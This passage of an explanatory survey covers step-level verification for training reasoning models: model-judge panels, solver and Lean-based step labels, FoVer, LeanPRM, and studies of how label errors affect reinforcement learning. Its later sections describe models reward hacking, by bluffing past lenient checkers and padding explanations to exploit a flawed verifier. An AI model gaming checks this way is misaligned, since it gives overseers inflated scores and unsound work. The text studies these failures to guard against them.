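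Using several different judges reduces the risk, though models trained on similar text can share misconceptions. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that feedback becomes more prone to correlated errors as it relies less on independent evidence. The problem can be serious. In ProofVerifier's audit, 12 of the 30 batches failed even though the models' verdicts on every proof were unanimous. Three of the five verdicts on each proof came from DeepSeek-R1, so the panel was less varied than it looks.

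Consulting people only when the judges disagree saves human time. Li, Yao and colleagues (2026) did this in *ToolPRMBench*, which covers AI agents that call software tools. Each of their 984 test cases pairs a correct action with a plausible wrong one. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 voted on whether the supposedly correct action was better. The team kept cases with three votes in favour, discarded those with three against, and had people review some of the split votes. In a random sample of 100 model-verified cases, human judgments agreed with the models' 96% of the time.

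With a sample of that size, the true rate could be between about 90% and 99%. The task was also easier than step labelling, because the judges only had to confirm which of two actions was better, and many of the correct actions came from known successful runs. Reviewing only split votes misses errors on which all the judges agree. To find those errors, people also have to check a random sample of the unanimous verdicts, as Yang's team did before accepting each batch of proofs.

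## Step labels from solvers and proof assistants

Solvers and proof assistants don't have the blind spots of model judges, but translating finished prose for them introduces errors. Two research teams avoid the translation by having a model write formal reasoning from the start. A program labels each step, and the teams train a PRM on the labels. The PRM then judges reasoning in ordinary language without a formal checker.

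### Testing a step with a solver

A program can look for a counterexample to a step by giving a solver the step's premises and the negation of its conclusion. The solver then checks whether they can all be true at once.

For step 4 of the sound fraction solution, the input to Z3 looks like this:

```
(declare-const x Real)
(assert (= (* 5 x) (* 2 (- (* 3 x) 7))))
(assert (not (= (* 5 x) (- (* 6 x) 14))))
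(check-sat)
```

Z3's notation puts each operation before its numbers, so the second line is the assumption 5x = 2(3x − 7) and the third is the negation of 5x = 6x − 14. No x satisfies both, so Z3 returns "unsat" and the step is valid. In the flawed copy, the third line is the negation of 5x = 6x − 7. Both lines hold at x = 14, so Z3 returns "sat" and the step gets the label "incorrect".

The test uses only the premises that the step cites. Kamoi and colleagues, whose FoVer system relies on this test, give an example with three premises: A implies B, B implies C, and A is true. A solution first derives B correctly, then derives C from B and "A implies B". C follows from the three original premises, but not from the two that the step cites, so the solver rejects the step. A human reader might excuse the error as a citation mistake.

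### FoVer: training on formal steps alone

FoVer's training data comes from two kinds of formal task. For logic, FoVer used multi-step deductions from the FLDx2 dataset. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B wrote formal solutions, and Z3 labelled each step. For mathematics, it used word problems at the level of GSM8K. The conditions of a problem became the premises, and a proposed answer became the statement to prove. Qwen 2.5 7B then wrote a proof for the proof assistant Isabelle, which supplied the labels. If a solution was not in a valid format, the model tried again.

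The result was 40,000 labelled steps, half from logic and half from mathematics, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect steps. Labelling needs only the model call that writes the solution, with no sampled completions. (Pei, Du and Jin (2025), in *FoVer*, describe a different system of the same name, which translates finished prose into logic.)

The team fine-tuned both models on these steps and tested them on reasoning in ordinary English. On ProcessBench they measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct step scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 50%. The best-of-7 columns show the percentage of questions answered correctly when the PRM chose among seven solutions:

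| PRM | ProcessBench AUROC | Best-of-7, logic | Best-of-7, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 67.4 | 48.9 | 53.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on FoVer | 77.3 | 50.6 | 54.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, untrained | 75.9 | 54.2 | 64.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, trained on FoVer | 85.8 | 56.6 | 66.2 |

Both models gained about ten points on ProcessBench. They gained about as much on the olympiad-level Omni-MATH (12.4 and 10.9 points) as on GSM8K (11.2 and 11.1), even though FoVer's own problems were easy ones, chosen to keep the Isabelle pipeline simple. Grade-school steps cannot have taught the models olympiad mathematics, so the training probably taught them to check steps more strictly using mathematics they already knew. In best-of-7 tests with Llama, training on 10,000 steps worked about as well as training on 40,000.

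AUROC measures only how well the scores rank steps. A PRM can rank steps well and still locate the first error poorly at a fixed cut-off such as 0.5, so these figures are not comparable with ProcessBench F1. The best-of-7 gains were much smaller, 1.4 to 2.4 points, and only the gains in mathematics were statistically significant.

Kamoi's team also tested tasks very different from the training data. With Llama, the average on two tests of whether one sentence follows from another rose from 47.8% to 55.6%, and the average on three puzzle tasks rose from 74.0% to 80.0%. With Qwen, the puzzle average rose by one point and the other average did not change.

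Training helped Llama catch a wrong step in one puzzle. Lisa saw Sarah at the office from 11am to 2pm, but a solution concluded that Sarah had visited an art show at exactly that time. The untrained model gave this step a score of 0.94, and the trained PRM gave it 0.06. Training could also make the PRM too strict. In another problem, a step rounded 245/45 to 5.44. The problem asked for a whole number, so the rounding made no difference, but training lowered the step's score from 1.00 to 0.68.

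Earlier researchers had trained models to write formal deductions and seen little improvement in their ordinary reasoning. Kamoi and colleagues think a PRM transfers better because it outputs "correct" or "incorrect" whether the step is a formula or a sentence, so formal training data changes its behaviour less.

### LeanPRM: writing each proof in prose and Lean together

FoVer's PRMs never see a prose argument in training. Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPRM*, get labels for prose by having a model write each step twice, once as a sentence and once as a line of Lean. This is one of their proofs, slightly shortened, that 2t ≤ 1 + t² for every real number t:

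| Prose step | Lean step |
|---|---|
| Squares are nonnegative, so (t − 1)² ≥ 0 | `have h1 : (t - 1) ^ 2 ≥ 0 := sq_nonneg (t - 1)` |
| Expanding gives (t − 1)² = t² − 2t + 1 | `have h2 : (t - 1) ^ 2 = t ^ 2 - 2 * t + 1 := by ring` |
| Therefore t² − 2t + 1 ≥ 0 | `rw [h2] at h1` |
| Rearranging gives 2t ≤ 1 + t² | `linarith [h1]` |

The team began with about 17,800 theorems that already had formal statements, mostly from two public collections, NuminaMath-LEAN and Lean-Workbook. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote most of the proofs, and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote an earlier subset. The model had one attempt at each proof and received no feedback from Lean, because a model that saw the error messages would repair its mistakes or give up. The prompt always asked for a genuine proof, so the mistakes are the kind such models make without being told to.

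Lean then compiled the proof. Since every sentence has its own Lean line, a compilation error points to one sentence. A second model read the proof and Lean's output, and chose one of four verdicts:

- The proof compiled and the prose matches it, so every step is correct.
- The mathematics fails at a particular step. That step and all later ones are incorrect.
- The mathematics is valid but the Lean code has a surface error, such as a missing bracket. The model may patch it once, and Lean checks the result.
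- The attempt is unusable, for instance because the prose and the Lean code describe different mathematics.

The model also sorted each failure into one of ten classes. Six are mathematical, such as an unjustified assumption or a missing case, and four concern the formalization. In one failed attempt, a sentence in the prose correctly used the fact that x − y divides xᵐ − yᵐ, but the Lean line cited the library's version in a form that Lean did not accept, so it would have been wrong to label the sentence "incorrect".

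After removing duplicates, unsuitable attempts and all proofs with failures in the four formalization classes, the team had 10,634 proofs (6,370 correct and 4,264 incorrect) with 152,005 step labels. Two model calls per theorem come to about 35,600 calls before retries, or roughly one for every four usable labels.

### How reliable the Lean labels are

Lafuente-Mercado's team had Claude Opus 5 audit 99 proofs from the unfiltered collection without seeing the labels. It disputed only one of the 52 proofs labelled correct. It found an error in 27 of the 47 labelled incorrect and none in the other 20.

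A second audit looked at where these disagreements came from. Opus 5 judged 30 flagged steps from each of six classes:

| Class of the first failure | Share of incorrect proofs before filtering | Flagged steps judged sound |
|---|---|---|
| Formalization: rewrite in the wrong direction | 2.7% | 28 of 30 |
| Formalization: theorem misapplied | 9.2% | 26 of 30 |
| Formalization: other | 9.5% | 26 of 30 |
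| Formalization: automation misused | 13.4% | 23 of 30 |
| Mathematics: unjustified assumption | 21.3% | 13 of 30 |
| Mathematics: invalid inequality bound | 11.3% | 13 of 30 |

Opus 5 judged 77% to 93% of the flagged steps in the formalization classes sound, which is why the team removed those proofs. But it also judged 43% of the flagged steps sound in each of the two largest mathematical classes, which make up about half of the remaining incorrect proofs. If the samples are representative, more than a fifth of the remaining incorrect proofs have a sound step marked as their first error, not counting the four mathematical classes that the audit did not cover. This estimate is rough, because 43% in a sample of 30 is compatible with a true share from 27% to 61%. Each mislabeled step can also make the labels of later steps wrong.

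The sorting and the audit both depend on model judges, and the auditor, Opus 5, comes from the same family as the models that wrote the proofs. It may also be too lenient, since its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.8, accepted most of the invalid proofs in Kong and colleagues' test. Some of the steps that Opus 5 passed may therefore contain real faults, and only a human audit could determine how many.

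One of the paper's examples shows how a bad label can survive the filter. The problem is to prove that, among 1,985 distinct numbers with no prime factor above 23, some four multiply to a perfect fourth power. There are nine possible primes, so each number has one of 512 patterns of odd and even exponents. Step 5 of the proof pairs numbers with the same pattern until at most 512 are left over, and concludes that n numbers yield at least (n − 512)/2 pairs. Lean rejected this step, which is labeled "unjustified assumption".

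The prose does justify this count, though. Whenever more than 512 numbers are left, two of them must share a pattern, and each pair uses up two numbers. The gap is in step 6, which counts the square roots of the products instead of the pairs. Different pairs can have the same root. For example, 1 × 16 and 2 × 8 both equal 4². The Lean code for step 5 already appears to count roots, which is probably why it failed even though the prose for that step was sound. The paper presents this as a case where a verifier trained on LeanPRM beat four commercial models, but two of them, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, flagged step 6 as the first error, which seems to be the better answer.

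Other labels depend on convention. If a proof stops before reaching its conclusion, its last step is labelled incorrect. In one case that step was "Let S denote the sum of all the a_i", which is a definition and cannot be false. The label is useful for identifying an incomplete proof, but it doesn't show whether the step is valid.

The verifier could also have done well in training just by recognising each proof's source, because NuminaMath-LEAN supplied 93% of the incorrect proofs and Lean-Workbook 75% of the correct ones. The team prevented this by repeating the rarer kind of proof within each source until both kinds were equally common. Lean-Workbook has only 284 incorrect proofs, so each appears about 17 times as often as a correct one. The writer could also have left gaps with `sorry`, a placeholder that lets an unfinished Lean proof compile. A text search found one training proof labelled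 correct that contained it.

### Lean labels compared with human labels

To test the labels, Lafuente-Mercado's team trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, as a verifier that reasons in writing before it labels each step and the whole proof. They used reinforcement learning. For a proof with an error, the reward was

r = 0.7 · R_c · R_i + 0.3 · V

where R_c is the share of correct steps that the verifier labels correct, R_i is the share of incorrect steps that it labels incorrect, and V is 1 if its overall verdict is right and 0 otherwise. Suppose steps 5 and 6 of a six-step proof are incorrect and the verifier flags only step 6. Then R_c is 1, R_i is 0.5 and the reward is 0.65. Because the two shares are multiplied, a verifier that gives every step the same label earns nothing from the first term when a proof has both kinds of step. On a proof without errors, the first term pays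 only if the verifier accepts every step.

The team trained a second verifier with the same recipe on PRM800K's human labels. A third model practised solving problems and received rewards for right final answers. Each had 500 updates. They tested the models on these five benchmarks:

- **LeanPRM-Bench** is a held-out set of 200 proofs from the LeanPRM pipeline. The score is the percentage of proofs in which every label is right.
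- **Hard2Verify** tests judgments of whole solutions here, scored by balanced accuracy.
- **ProcessBench** uses the usual F1.
- **PRMBench** measures how often the verifier finds the first error.
- **IMO-GradingBench** has about 1,000 human-graded proofs for 30 olympiad problems. The score is balanced accuracy at separating fully correct proofs from the rest.

| Verifier | LeanPRM-Bench | Hard2Verify | ProcessBench | PRMBench | IMO-GradingBench |
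|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 48.2 | 37.1 | 74.3 | 42.5 | 53.8 |
| Trained to solve problems | 48.3 | 33.6 | 71.2 | 41.5 | 52.4 |
| Trained on PRM800K | 60.3 | 63.1 | 83.0 | 43.3 | 57.0 |
| Trained on LeanPRM | 74.7 | 72.8 | 74.9 | 47.4 | 66.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 71.7 | 83.1 | 84.9 | 48.6 | 80.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 80.3 | 81.0 | 84.5 | 47.6 | 81.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 78.3 | 86.0 | 84.7 | 48.6 | 85.4 |
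| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.3 | 85.5 | 79.8 | 47.1 | 83.2 |

The LeanPRM verifier beat the PRM800K verifier on four benchmarks, by 4.1 to 14.4 points. The largest gap was on LeanPRM-Bench, where the training and test labels came from the same pipeline, so part of it may come from learning that pipeline's conventions and mistakes. The gains of more than nine points on Hard2Verify and IMO-GradingBench are better evidence, because people graded those solutions. Training the third model to solve problems raised its accuracy on its own validation problems from 30.0% to 47.5% but did not improve its verification.

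On ProcessBench, the LeanPRM verifier lost by 8.1 points and barely improved on the untrained model. The team points out that ProcessBench's short solutions resemble PRM800K's. ProcessBench also counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the validity of the solution, while LeanPRM marks the first unjustified step. A verifier trained on LeanPRM should therefore flag errors too early. In a separate, longer training run, the number of flags placed before the experts' first error rose from 158 to 379. But sound steps mislabeled "incorrect" would produce the same pattern, so label noise may account for part of the loss. The team did not check whether the early flags fell on sound steps.

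The commercial models did much better than the LeanPRM verifier on Hard2Verify and IMO-GradingBench, without any special training. The verifier roughly matched them on PRMBench and beat Claude Sonnet 5 on LeanPRM-Bench. That is a good result for a 4-billion-parameter model, but a developer with access to a leading model would still get better verdicts on olympiad proofs by prompting that model.

The larger, 8-billion-parameter verifier gained less from training. It scored 75.0% on LeanPRM-Bench, about the same as the smaller one, and its scores on ProcessBench and PRMBench hardly changed.

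Better labels also improved proof selection only slightly. When each verifier chose among 16 proofs from IMO-GradingBench, the LeanPRM verifier picked a fully correct one 35.9% of the time and the PRM800K verifier 33.2%, compared with 32.4% for random choice. The PRM800K verifier accepted about 79% of the proofs, although only 30% were correct, so its choices were close to random.

LeanPRM differs from PRM800K in both its labels and its content, since it consists of proofs and PRM800K consists of solutions with final answers. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues did not train a verifier on the same proofs with labels from a model judge, so the results do not show how much of the gain comes from Lean.

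Unlike sampled completions, LeanPRM can label proofs, but only when the theorem has a formal statement and a model can express each step in Lean. Nearly all its data comes from competition-style algebra, inequalities and number theory. The team expects LeanPRM to improve as provers do, because stronger provers will write longer and harder proofs. Stronger provers should also make fewer purely formal mistakes, which would reduce the noisiest part of the labelling.

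### Lean as a source of rewards

A program can also check steps while a model is training, without a PRM. This is simplest when the model's output is a Lean proof. In *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, Kim and Yun (2026) assign a reward to every tactic, a command that advances the proof. If the whole proof passes, each tactic gets 1. If it fails, each tactic before the first error gets −0.05, and the faulty tactic and all later ones get −0.1.

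The method then subtracts the average success rate on that theorem. If a quarter of the attempts succeed, every tactic in a successful proof ends up with 0.75, a sound tactic in a failed proof with −0.30, and a faulty one with −0.35. Training adds this value to the usual reward for the whole proof, but only at the first token of each tactic. That token usually specifies the kind of move, such as `apply` or `intro`, so choosing it is the main decision in the step.

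The gains were small. With 64 attempts per problem, a 7-billion-parameter prover called STP-Lean improved from 56.7% to 59.2% on MiniF2F, a set of formal competition problems. Training on whole-proof rewards alone gave about half that gain. On ProofNet, a set of undergraduate problems, STP-Lean stayed at about 19% with either method. A second prover gained 0.6 points on MiniF2F and 0.8 on ProofNet.

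One possible reason is that the penalties for sound and faulty tactics in the same failed proof differ by only 0.05, so most of the extra signal still reflects whether the proof succeeded. Giving both kinds of tactic the same penalty raised the score in one of the four tests and lowered it in the other three, by about a point or less each time. When Kim and Yun used tactic rewards without the whole-proof reward, STP-Lean scored only 56.8% on MiniF2F with 64 attempts.

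Lean checks exactly what the model wrote, so there is no translation step that could introduce errors. For the same reason, the method works only for proofs written in Lean.

*Pushing the Boundaries of Natural Reasoning* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies formal checks to reasoning in ordinary language instead. The framework alternates between prose and formal logic as the model writes, and training penalises fallacies in the intermediate steps. This covers a wider range of reasoning than Lean proofs do, since many everyday arguments have a logical form, but it helps only where the formal version matches the prose.

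### Rules that come with the task

Some tasks outside mathematics already prescribe their steps. Researchers who combine medical trials in a systematic review have to rate each trial's risk of bias, and published guidelines specify which questions to ask and how the answers determine the rating. *Beyond Outcome Verification* (Pronesti, Belz and Hou, 2026) uses this structure to reward a model's steps.

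To rate the randomisation of a trial, for example, the model answers four questions. If the paper does not report how patients were assigned to groups, the risk of bias is moderate. If the method was not random, the risk is high. If people could predict the sequence of assignments, the risk is moderate. If the groups were probably unbalanced at the start, the risk is high. Otherwise it is low. The model earns a reward for asking the right question at each step, another for the right answer, and a final one for the right rating.

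The team trained Qwen2.5-7B with different combinations of rewards. The table gives results on 1,846 test cases. Macro-F1 averages the F1 for each risk level, so rare ratings count as much as common ones:

| Rewards in training | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 32.9 | 31.6 |
| Final rating only | 81.5 | 70.2 |
| Final rating and a language-model judge's step scores | 78.2 | 56.1 |
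| Final rating and scores from a medical PRM | 76.8 | 53.4 |
| Final rating and the right questions | 83.1 | 71.8 |
| Final rating, questions and answers | 87.9 | 76.7 |
| Questions and answers, without the final rating | 40.2 | 35.3 |

Adding checks of questions and answers to the final-rating reward raised accuracy by 6.4 points. The paper's figures show that the judge and the medical PRM both made the model worse, although its text describes both as a substantial improvement over outcome-only training. Step rewards helped little without the final rating. On two other test sets, adding step rewards to the final-rating reward raised accuracy by 2.1 and 3.9 points.

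The "verifiable" step checks still depend on a language model's judgment. A program compares the answers of the model being checked with reference answers that Llama 3.1 405B wrote after reading the trial and the correct final rating. Llama therefore had to make judgments about a medical paper, such as whether the trial's groups were balanced. Two master's students checked 20 of these worked assessments and found 96.7% of the answers correct.

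Applying the rules to the model's own answers shows whether its final rating follows from them, without any need for reference answers. After training with step rewards, the rating followed from the answers in 89.5% of cases, compared with 50.7% for the much larger Llama 3.1 405B without this training. The same check could be used for other tasks with a fixed decision procedure, such as eligibility assessments or safety checklists, but it doesn't show whether the answers themselves are true.

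Step labels can be more reliable in games because the quality of a move does not depend on a reader's opinion. In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that training on final outcomes alone can raise accuracy while making the written reasoning less accurate or even inconsistent. Their method rewards both correct outcomes and accurate reasoning. In experiments that included predicting chess moves, it cut the error in the model's win-rate estimates by up to 30% without lowering its accuracy.

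### Contracts between the parts of a program

*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Bhat, 2026) leaves the main model unchanged and learns a program that does the reasoning in separate parts. The parts include ordinary code and small language models, each trained for one operation, such as splitting a request into tasks or choosing a software tool. Every part has a contract, a set of conditions that its output must meet. For example, a list of tasks must respect the declared order of dependencies, and a tool call must use an existing tool with arguments of the right type. A broken contract shows which part produced the faulty output.

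Bhat distinguishes two levels of assurance. Deterministic contracts cover properties that a program can check exhaustively, such as whether every piece of extracted text appears word for word in the source. Empirical contracts catch some bad outputs from the language models, but an output can satisfy one and still be wrong. For example, a contract might check that a flight's departure date is a valid date from the customer's message, but this check would still pass if the program had picked the return date by mistake.

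On a coding benchmark and a set of simulated customer-service tasks, models of about 30 billion parameters with these programs scored an average of 27.8 points higher than reinforcement learning with a matched budget. When Bhat replaced the guided search for a good program with random choices among programs that met the same type rules, the median score fell from 65.6% to 17.5%, so contracts alone do not explain the result. The search works backwards from the required output to find which part should change, so the step checks helped mainly by giving the search precise information about failures.

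The method suits software agents, code and other work where each stage has a specified output. Bhat excludes summarisation and open-ended writing, where quality depends on judgment. A contract could require a legal brief to quote its precedents accurately, but a lawyer or a model judge would still have to decide whether a precedent applies to the case.

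## What label errors do when a model is trained against them

When a PRM ranks a fixed set of solutions, its mistakes affect only the steps in that set. Reinforcement learning trains the model to write more of whatever the PRM scores highly, including bad steps, so a rare labelling error can become common. *Causal Reward Adjustment* (2025) describes a related problem that occurs even without training, where searches follow logically flawed steps because a PRM scored them highly. But a search can only choose among steps the model already tends to write.

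### Approving a bad step and rejecting a good one

Suppose at one difficult step a model either tries to derive the result, and succeeds half the time, or bluffs by stating a result without deriving it. Bluffs are never valid, and at first the model bluffs 1% of the time. Each approved step earns a reward of 1. In a simplified version of training, each round multiplies the odds of bluffing by e^(B − H), where B is the average reward for a bluff and H is the average reward for an honest attempt.

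| Checker | H | B | Wrong labels at the start | Bluffs after 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no errors | 0.5 | 0 | 0% | under 0.01% |
| Approves 90% of bluffs | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9% | 97% |
| Rejects 40% of valid steps | 0.3 | 0 | 20% | under 0.01% |

The lenient checker starts with far fewer wrong labels, but training against it ruins the model. The model's average reward rises from 0.50 to 0.89 while its share of valid steps falls from about 50% to under 2%. The same checker would have looked excellent for ranking solutions from the untrained model, because only 4% of the groups of four would contain a bluff.

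If the strict checker rejects valid steps at random, it mainly slows learning. It cuts the average reward for a valid step from 1 to 0.6, so good and bad attempts are harder to tell apart. But if it always rejected valid arguments from symmetry, for example, the model would learn to avoid them.

### An experiment with an exact checker

In most reasoning tasks, nobody can measure this damage directly because there is no perfect checker to compare with the flawed one. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, chose a task that has one. A small program decides whether to allow or block an AI agent's action, using ten features such as the tool, the target and the agent's level of authorisation. A language model must explain the decision by citing the features responsible for it.

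There are only 124,416 combinations of features, so a computer can try them all. For each decision, it finds every minimal sufficient reason, a smallest set of features that fixes the decision whatever values the other features take. The exact reward is an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of cited features that belong to such a reason) and recall (how fully the explanation covers one such reason), minus small penalties for excessive length or the wrong decision.

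The team then built seven flawed checkers. They trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, against each for 150 updates, while the exact checker scored every explanation without influencing training. The model started with a true score of 0.731 on programs it had not seen in training. Where the table shows two figures, they come from two runs:

| Checker used in training | True score afterwards | Updates with no signal |
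|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.838, 0.905 | 11, 24 |
| One rule of the program missing | 0.875, 0.840 | 16, 4 |
| Language model identifies the cited features | 0.865 | 26 |
| Some related features treated as one | 0.844, 0.806 | 9, 12 |
| Random errors in 5% of features | 0.821 | 0 |
| Random errors in 15% of features | 0.678, 0.648 | 0, 0 |
| Random errors in 30% of features | 0.641 | 0 |
| Decision only, reasons ignored | 0.714 | 137 |
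| Recall without precision | 0.692 | 75 |
| Sufficiency without precision | 0.667, 0.639 | 68, 51 |

The sufficiency checker tests only whether the cited features are enough to determine the decision. Citing more features can never lower that score, so the model learned to pad its explanations. In one case it cited eight features when three determined the decision. If those three form the only minimal reason, precision is 3/8, recall is 1 and the exact F1 is 0.55, but the sufficiency checker gives a perfect score. By the end of the first run, the checker's average score on the test explanations was 0.940, while the true average was 0.667. The recall checker had a similar weakness, which the model exploited in the same way.

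The decision-only checker failed for another reason. The method compares eight explanations of the same decision and reinforces the better ones. Nearly all the explanations included the right decision, so they received equal scores and the model learned nothing from most updates.

Random errors lowered scores on average, and the team describes their effect as dilution of the training signal. That description is too mild for the runs with 15% and 30% errors, which left the model worse than it started and about as bad as the padded runs. The sufficiency runs did their damage faster, in 82 and 99 effective updates compared with 150 for the noisy runs. The harm from random errors would also have been easier for a developer to notice, because the reported score fell even faster than the true one.

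Arunkumar's team summarises the damage, meaning the true score lost relative to exact training, as

damage ≈ β · s · u

where s is the probability that the checker scores the worse of two explanations higher, and u is the share of updates with a signal. The fitted β was 1.81 for checkers that score too high and 0.77 for those that score too low. Errors towards approval therefore did about 2.3 times as much damage per unit of ranking error (95% interval 1.7 to 7.3). Errors that preserve the ranking did little harm. The checker with a missing rule scored explanations far too low, but the training compares explanations with each other, so the model still improved.

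A second implementation reproduced the direction of these results but not their size. The sufficiency checker did some damage in all ten runs, clearly in seven, but the loss ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 originally. The ratio between the two kinds of error was 3.2, with an interval from 1.0 to 10.5. When the team gave Phi-3.5-mini more preliminary training, the damage rose from 0.017 to 0.087, which suggests that better models may exploit a checker more.

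Padding also carried over to real access policies. The model that had learned to pad had the highest F1 of all the versions tested, 0.779, because citing nearly everything happened to suit those policies, but its precision was tied for the lowest.

These experiments used models of at most about 4 billion parameters and one narrow task with no chain of mathematical steps. Several checkers had only one run in the original experiment. Other research complicates the case for preferring strict checkers. Arunkumar and colleagues cite a study of GSM8K in which random wrong rejections did more harm than random wrong approvals, and another on arithmetic in which systematic errors had effects ranging from delay to collapse. Wrong approvals are dangerous when they follow a pattern the model can reproduce. Random ones give the model nothing to learn, because no particular kind of bad step is reliably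 approved.

Many errors in step labels do follow a pattern. Model judges often accept confident claims with missing justifications, and a model can easily learn to write more such claims. The doubtful labels found in LeanPRM's audit mostly mark sound steps as wrong, which is probably safer than accepting flawed ones. The language-model judge in the table did no measurable harm, but its task was much easier than judging a proof. It only listed which features an explanation cited, and a program calculated the score.

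### How often steps need checking

Rewarding only the final answer avoids exploitable step scores, but the earlier a step comes, the less information the final answer contains about it. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) proves how quickly that information decreases. In its model, a learner sees many complete solutions and whether each succeeded, and tries to work out whether a particular early step was good.

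Let Δ² measure how strongly the quality of a step affects the outcome when nothing follows it. Each later step blurs the difference, because good and bad starting points can lead to similar continuations, and only a fraction η of the signal survives. After d more steps the signal is Δ²ηᵈ, and detecting it takes roughly 1/(Δ²ηᵈ) solutions. With n solutions, the furthest step a learner can evaluate is therefore about

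d = ln(nΔ²) / ln(1/η)

steps before the end. Emadi calls this distance the critical horizon. With η = 0.85, Δ² = 0.2 and 10,000 solutions, it is 47 steps. Ten times as many solutions would add only 14 steps, and evaluating a step 100 steps from the end would take about 57 million. With η = 0.90, the original 10,000 reach back 72 steps.

Sampling several completions from the same point has limited benefit because their outcomes are correlated. If the correlation is ρ, any number of completions is worth at most 1/ρ independent ones, or ten when ρ is 0.1.

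A step label in the middle of a solution provides a closer outcome from which to judge earlier steps. The hardest step to evaluate is then the one furthest from the next check. If the signal fades at the same rate throughout, evenly spaced checks make that step as easy to evaluate as possible. Stretches where the signal fades faster need checks closer together. To keep the number of solutions from growing exponentially with length H, the number of checks must grow at least in proportion to H / log H. Going from 100 steps to 1,000 would require nearly seven times as many checks. Experts could skip some steps, but longer reasoning would still need almost proportionally more of their time.

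Emadi also warns against rewarding the sum of step scores. A solution with 100 steps, each 99% likely to be correct, has an expected total of 99 but only a 37% chance of containing no error. Emadi proposes starting with the sum, which is easier to learn from, and gradually moving to the product of the scores.

The proofs depend on a simplified model in which labels are accurate and a solution succeeds only if every step is valid. The second assumption fails when faulty steps lead to a right answer, which is common on hard problems. Emadi also notes that Jia and colleagues showed in 2025 that outcome and process supervision need broadly similar amounts of data under standard assumptions. Those assumptions limit how far the situations a model must learn about can differ from its training data, but Emadi argues that this difference grows exponentially for long reasoning. The spacing rule is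 more useful than the exact horizons because η and Δ² are hard to measure for a real model.

### The case against step rewards

In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero without step rewards, by checking final answers and response format. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or 86.7% with majority voting. This does not contradict Emadi's bounds, because raising the overall success rate does not require knowing which early step was at fault.

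The company had tried PRMs early in the project and abandoned them. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which summarises the original report, the team found it hard to define a small step in general reasoning and hard to judge whether one was correct. They also thought the model being trained would inevitably exploit a model-based PRM, and they did not want to keep retraining the PRM. Running one would have taken considerable computation. Each of R1-Zero's 10,400 updates used 16 solutions to each of 32 questions, for about 5.3 million solutions in all, and each solution could run to tens of thousands of tokens. A simple program can check that many final answers, but a PRM would have had to read every step.

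DeepSeek found similar problems outside reasoning tasks. When it later trained R1 to be helpful and harmless, it used preference-based reward models only in the last 400 of 1,700 updates, because longer use could lead to reward hacking. But DeepSeek's report gives no scores for a model trained with a PRM, so readers cannot tell how much of the failure came from step rewards in general and how much from the PRMs of the time.

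Final-answer rewards are still the usual choice where a program can check the result. In their 2026 survey of training beyond human supervision, Yang and colleagues describe comparing mathematical answers with known ones and running tests on code as the most direct way to get feedback at scale. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says that comparing several answers to the same question shows which strategies work. If four of 16 answers are right, DeepSeek's method gives each right answer a training weight of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, without scoring any steps.

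The guide also argues that step rewards would have prevented R1-Zero from learning to correct itself. That is speculative, but a PRM trained under the first-error convention may give no credit for finding and fixing a mistake.

None of these arguments helps with proofs. For proofs, DeepSeek returned to a trained verifier in DeepSeekMath-V2, although the verifier scores whole proofs rather than single steps.

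### Combining the two signals

Outcome rewards can also reinforce bad reasoning. *Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of finding a counterfeit among four coins that should weigh 1, 2, 3 and 5 grams. A solution begins by weighing the 1- and 2-gram coins against the 3- and 5-gram coins. The two sides would differ even if every coin were genuine, so the deductions that follow are unsupported, but the solution still reaches the right answer, two weighings. In 2,000 samples from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Claude judged the reasoning faulty in 26% of those with correct answers.

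*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures, but does not claim to have shown, that final-answer rewards teach models such habits. Under these rewards, guessing an answer and then checking that it fits earns more than giving up and exactly as much as deriving the answer.

Adding PRM scores to the reward seems an obvious remedy, but Ye and colleagues warn that it invites exploitation. Training produces solutions unlike those the PRM has learned from, and its mistakes on them become part of the reward. Their alternative, PROF, uses the PRM only to choose which solutions to train on:

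1. The model writes several solutions, and a program checks their final answers.
2. A PRM scores every step, and the program averages the scores for each solution.
3. Among the right-answer solutions, it keeps those with the highest averages. Among the wrong ones, it keeps those with the lowest, or a random selection.
4. It keeps the two groups as equal in size as possible and trains on them using only the outcome reward.

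Under PROF, a solution with a wrong answer can never earn a positive reward, however highly the PRM scores it. But the PRM's mistakes can affect which right-answer solutions the model imitates, so there is still some pressure towards steps that merely look good.

The filter is useful but far from thorough. Discarding the lower-scoring half of the right-answer solutions removed 66% of those with faulty reasoning, compared with about 50% if half had been discarded at random. This lowered the share of faulty solutions only from 26% to about 18%. Ye's team reports that PROF still improved accuracy and reasoning quality, and beat the baselines by almost two percentage points with equal computation. It also worked with a weaker PRM.

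*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) proposes a stricter combination, which gives the outcome reward only if every step passes a check. A solution with a convincing but invalid step is then rewarded only if the checker accepts that step and the final answer is right. However, this makes the reward sensitive to wrong rejections. If a checker independently rejects 5% of valid steps, only about 60% of sound ten-step solutions receive any reward.

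### When the graded text is the model's reasoning

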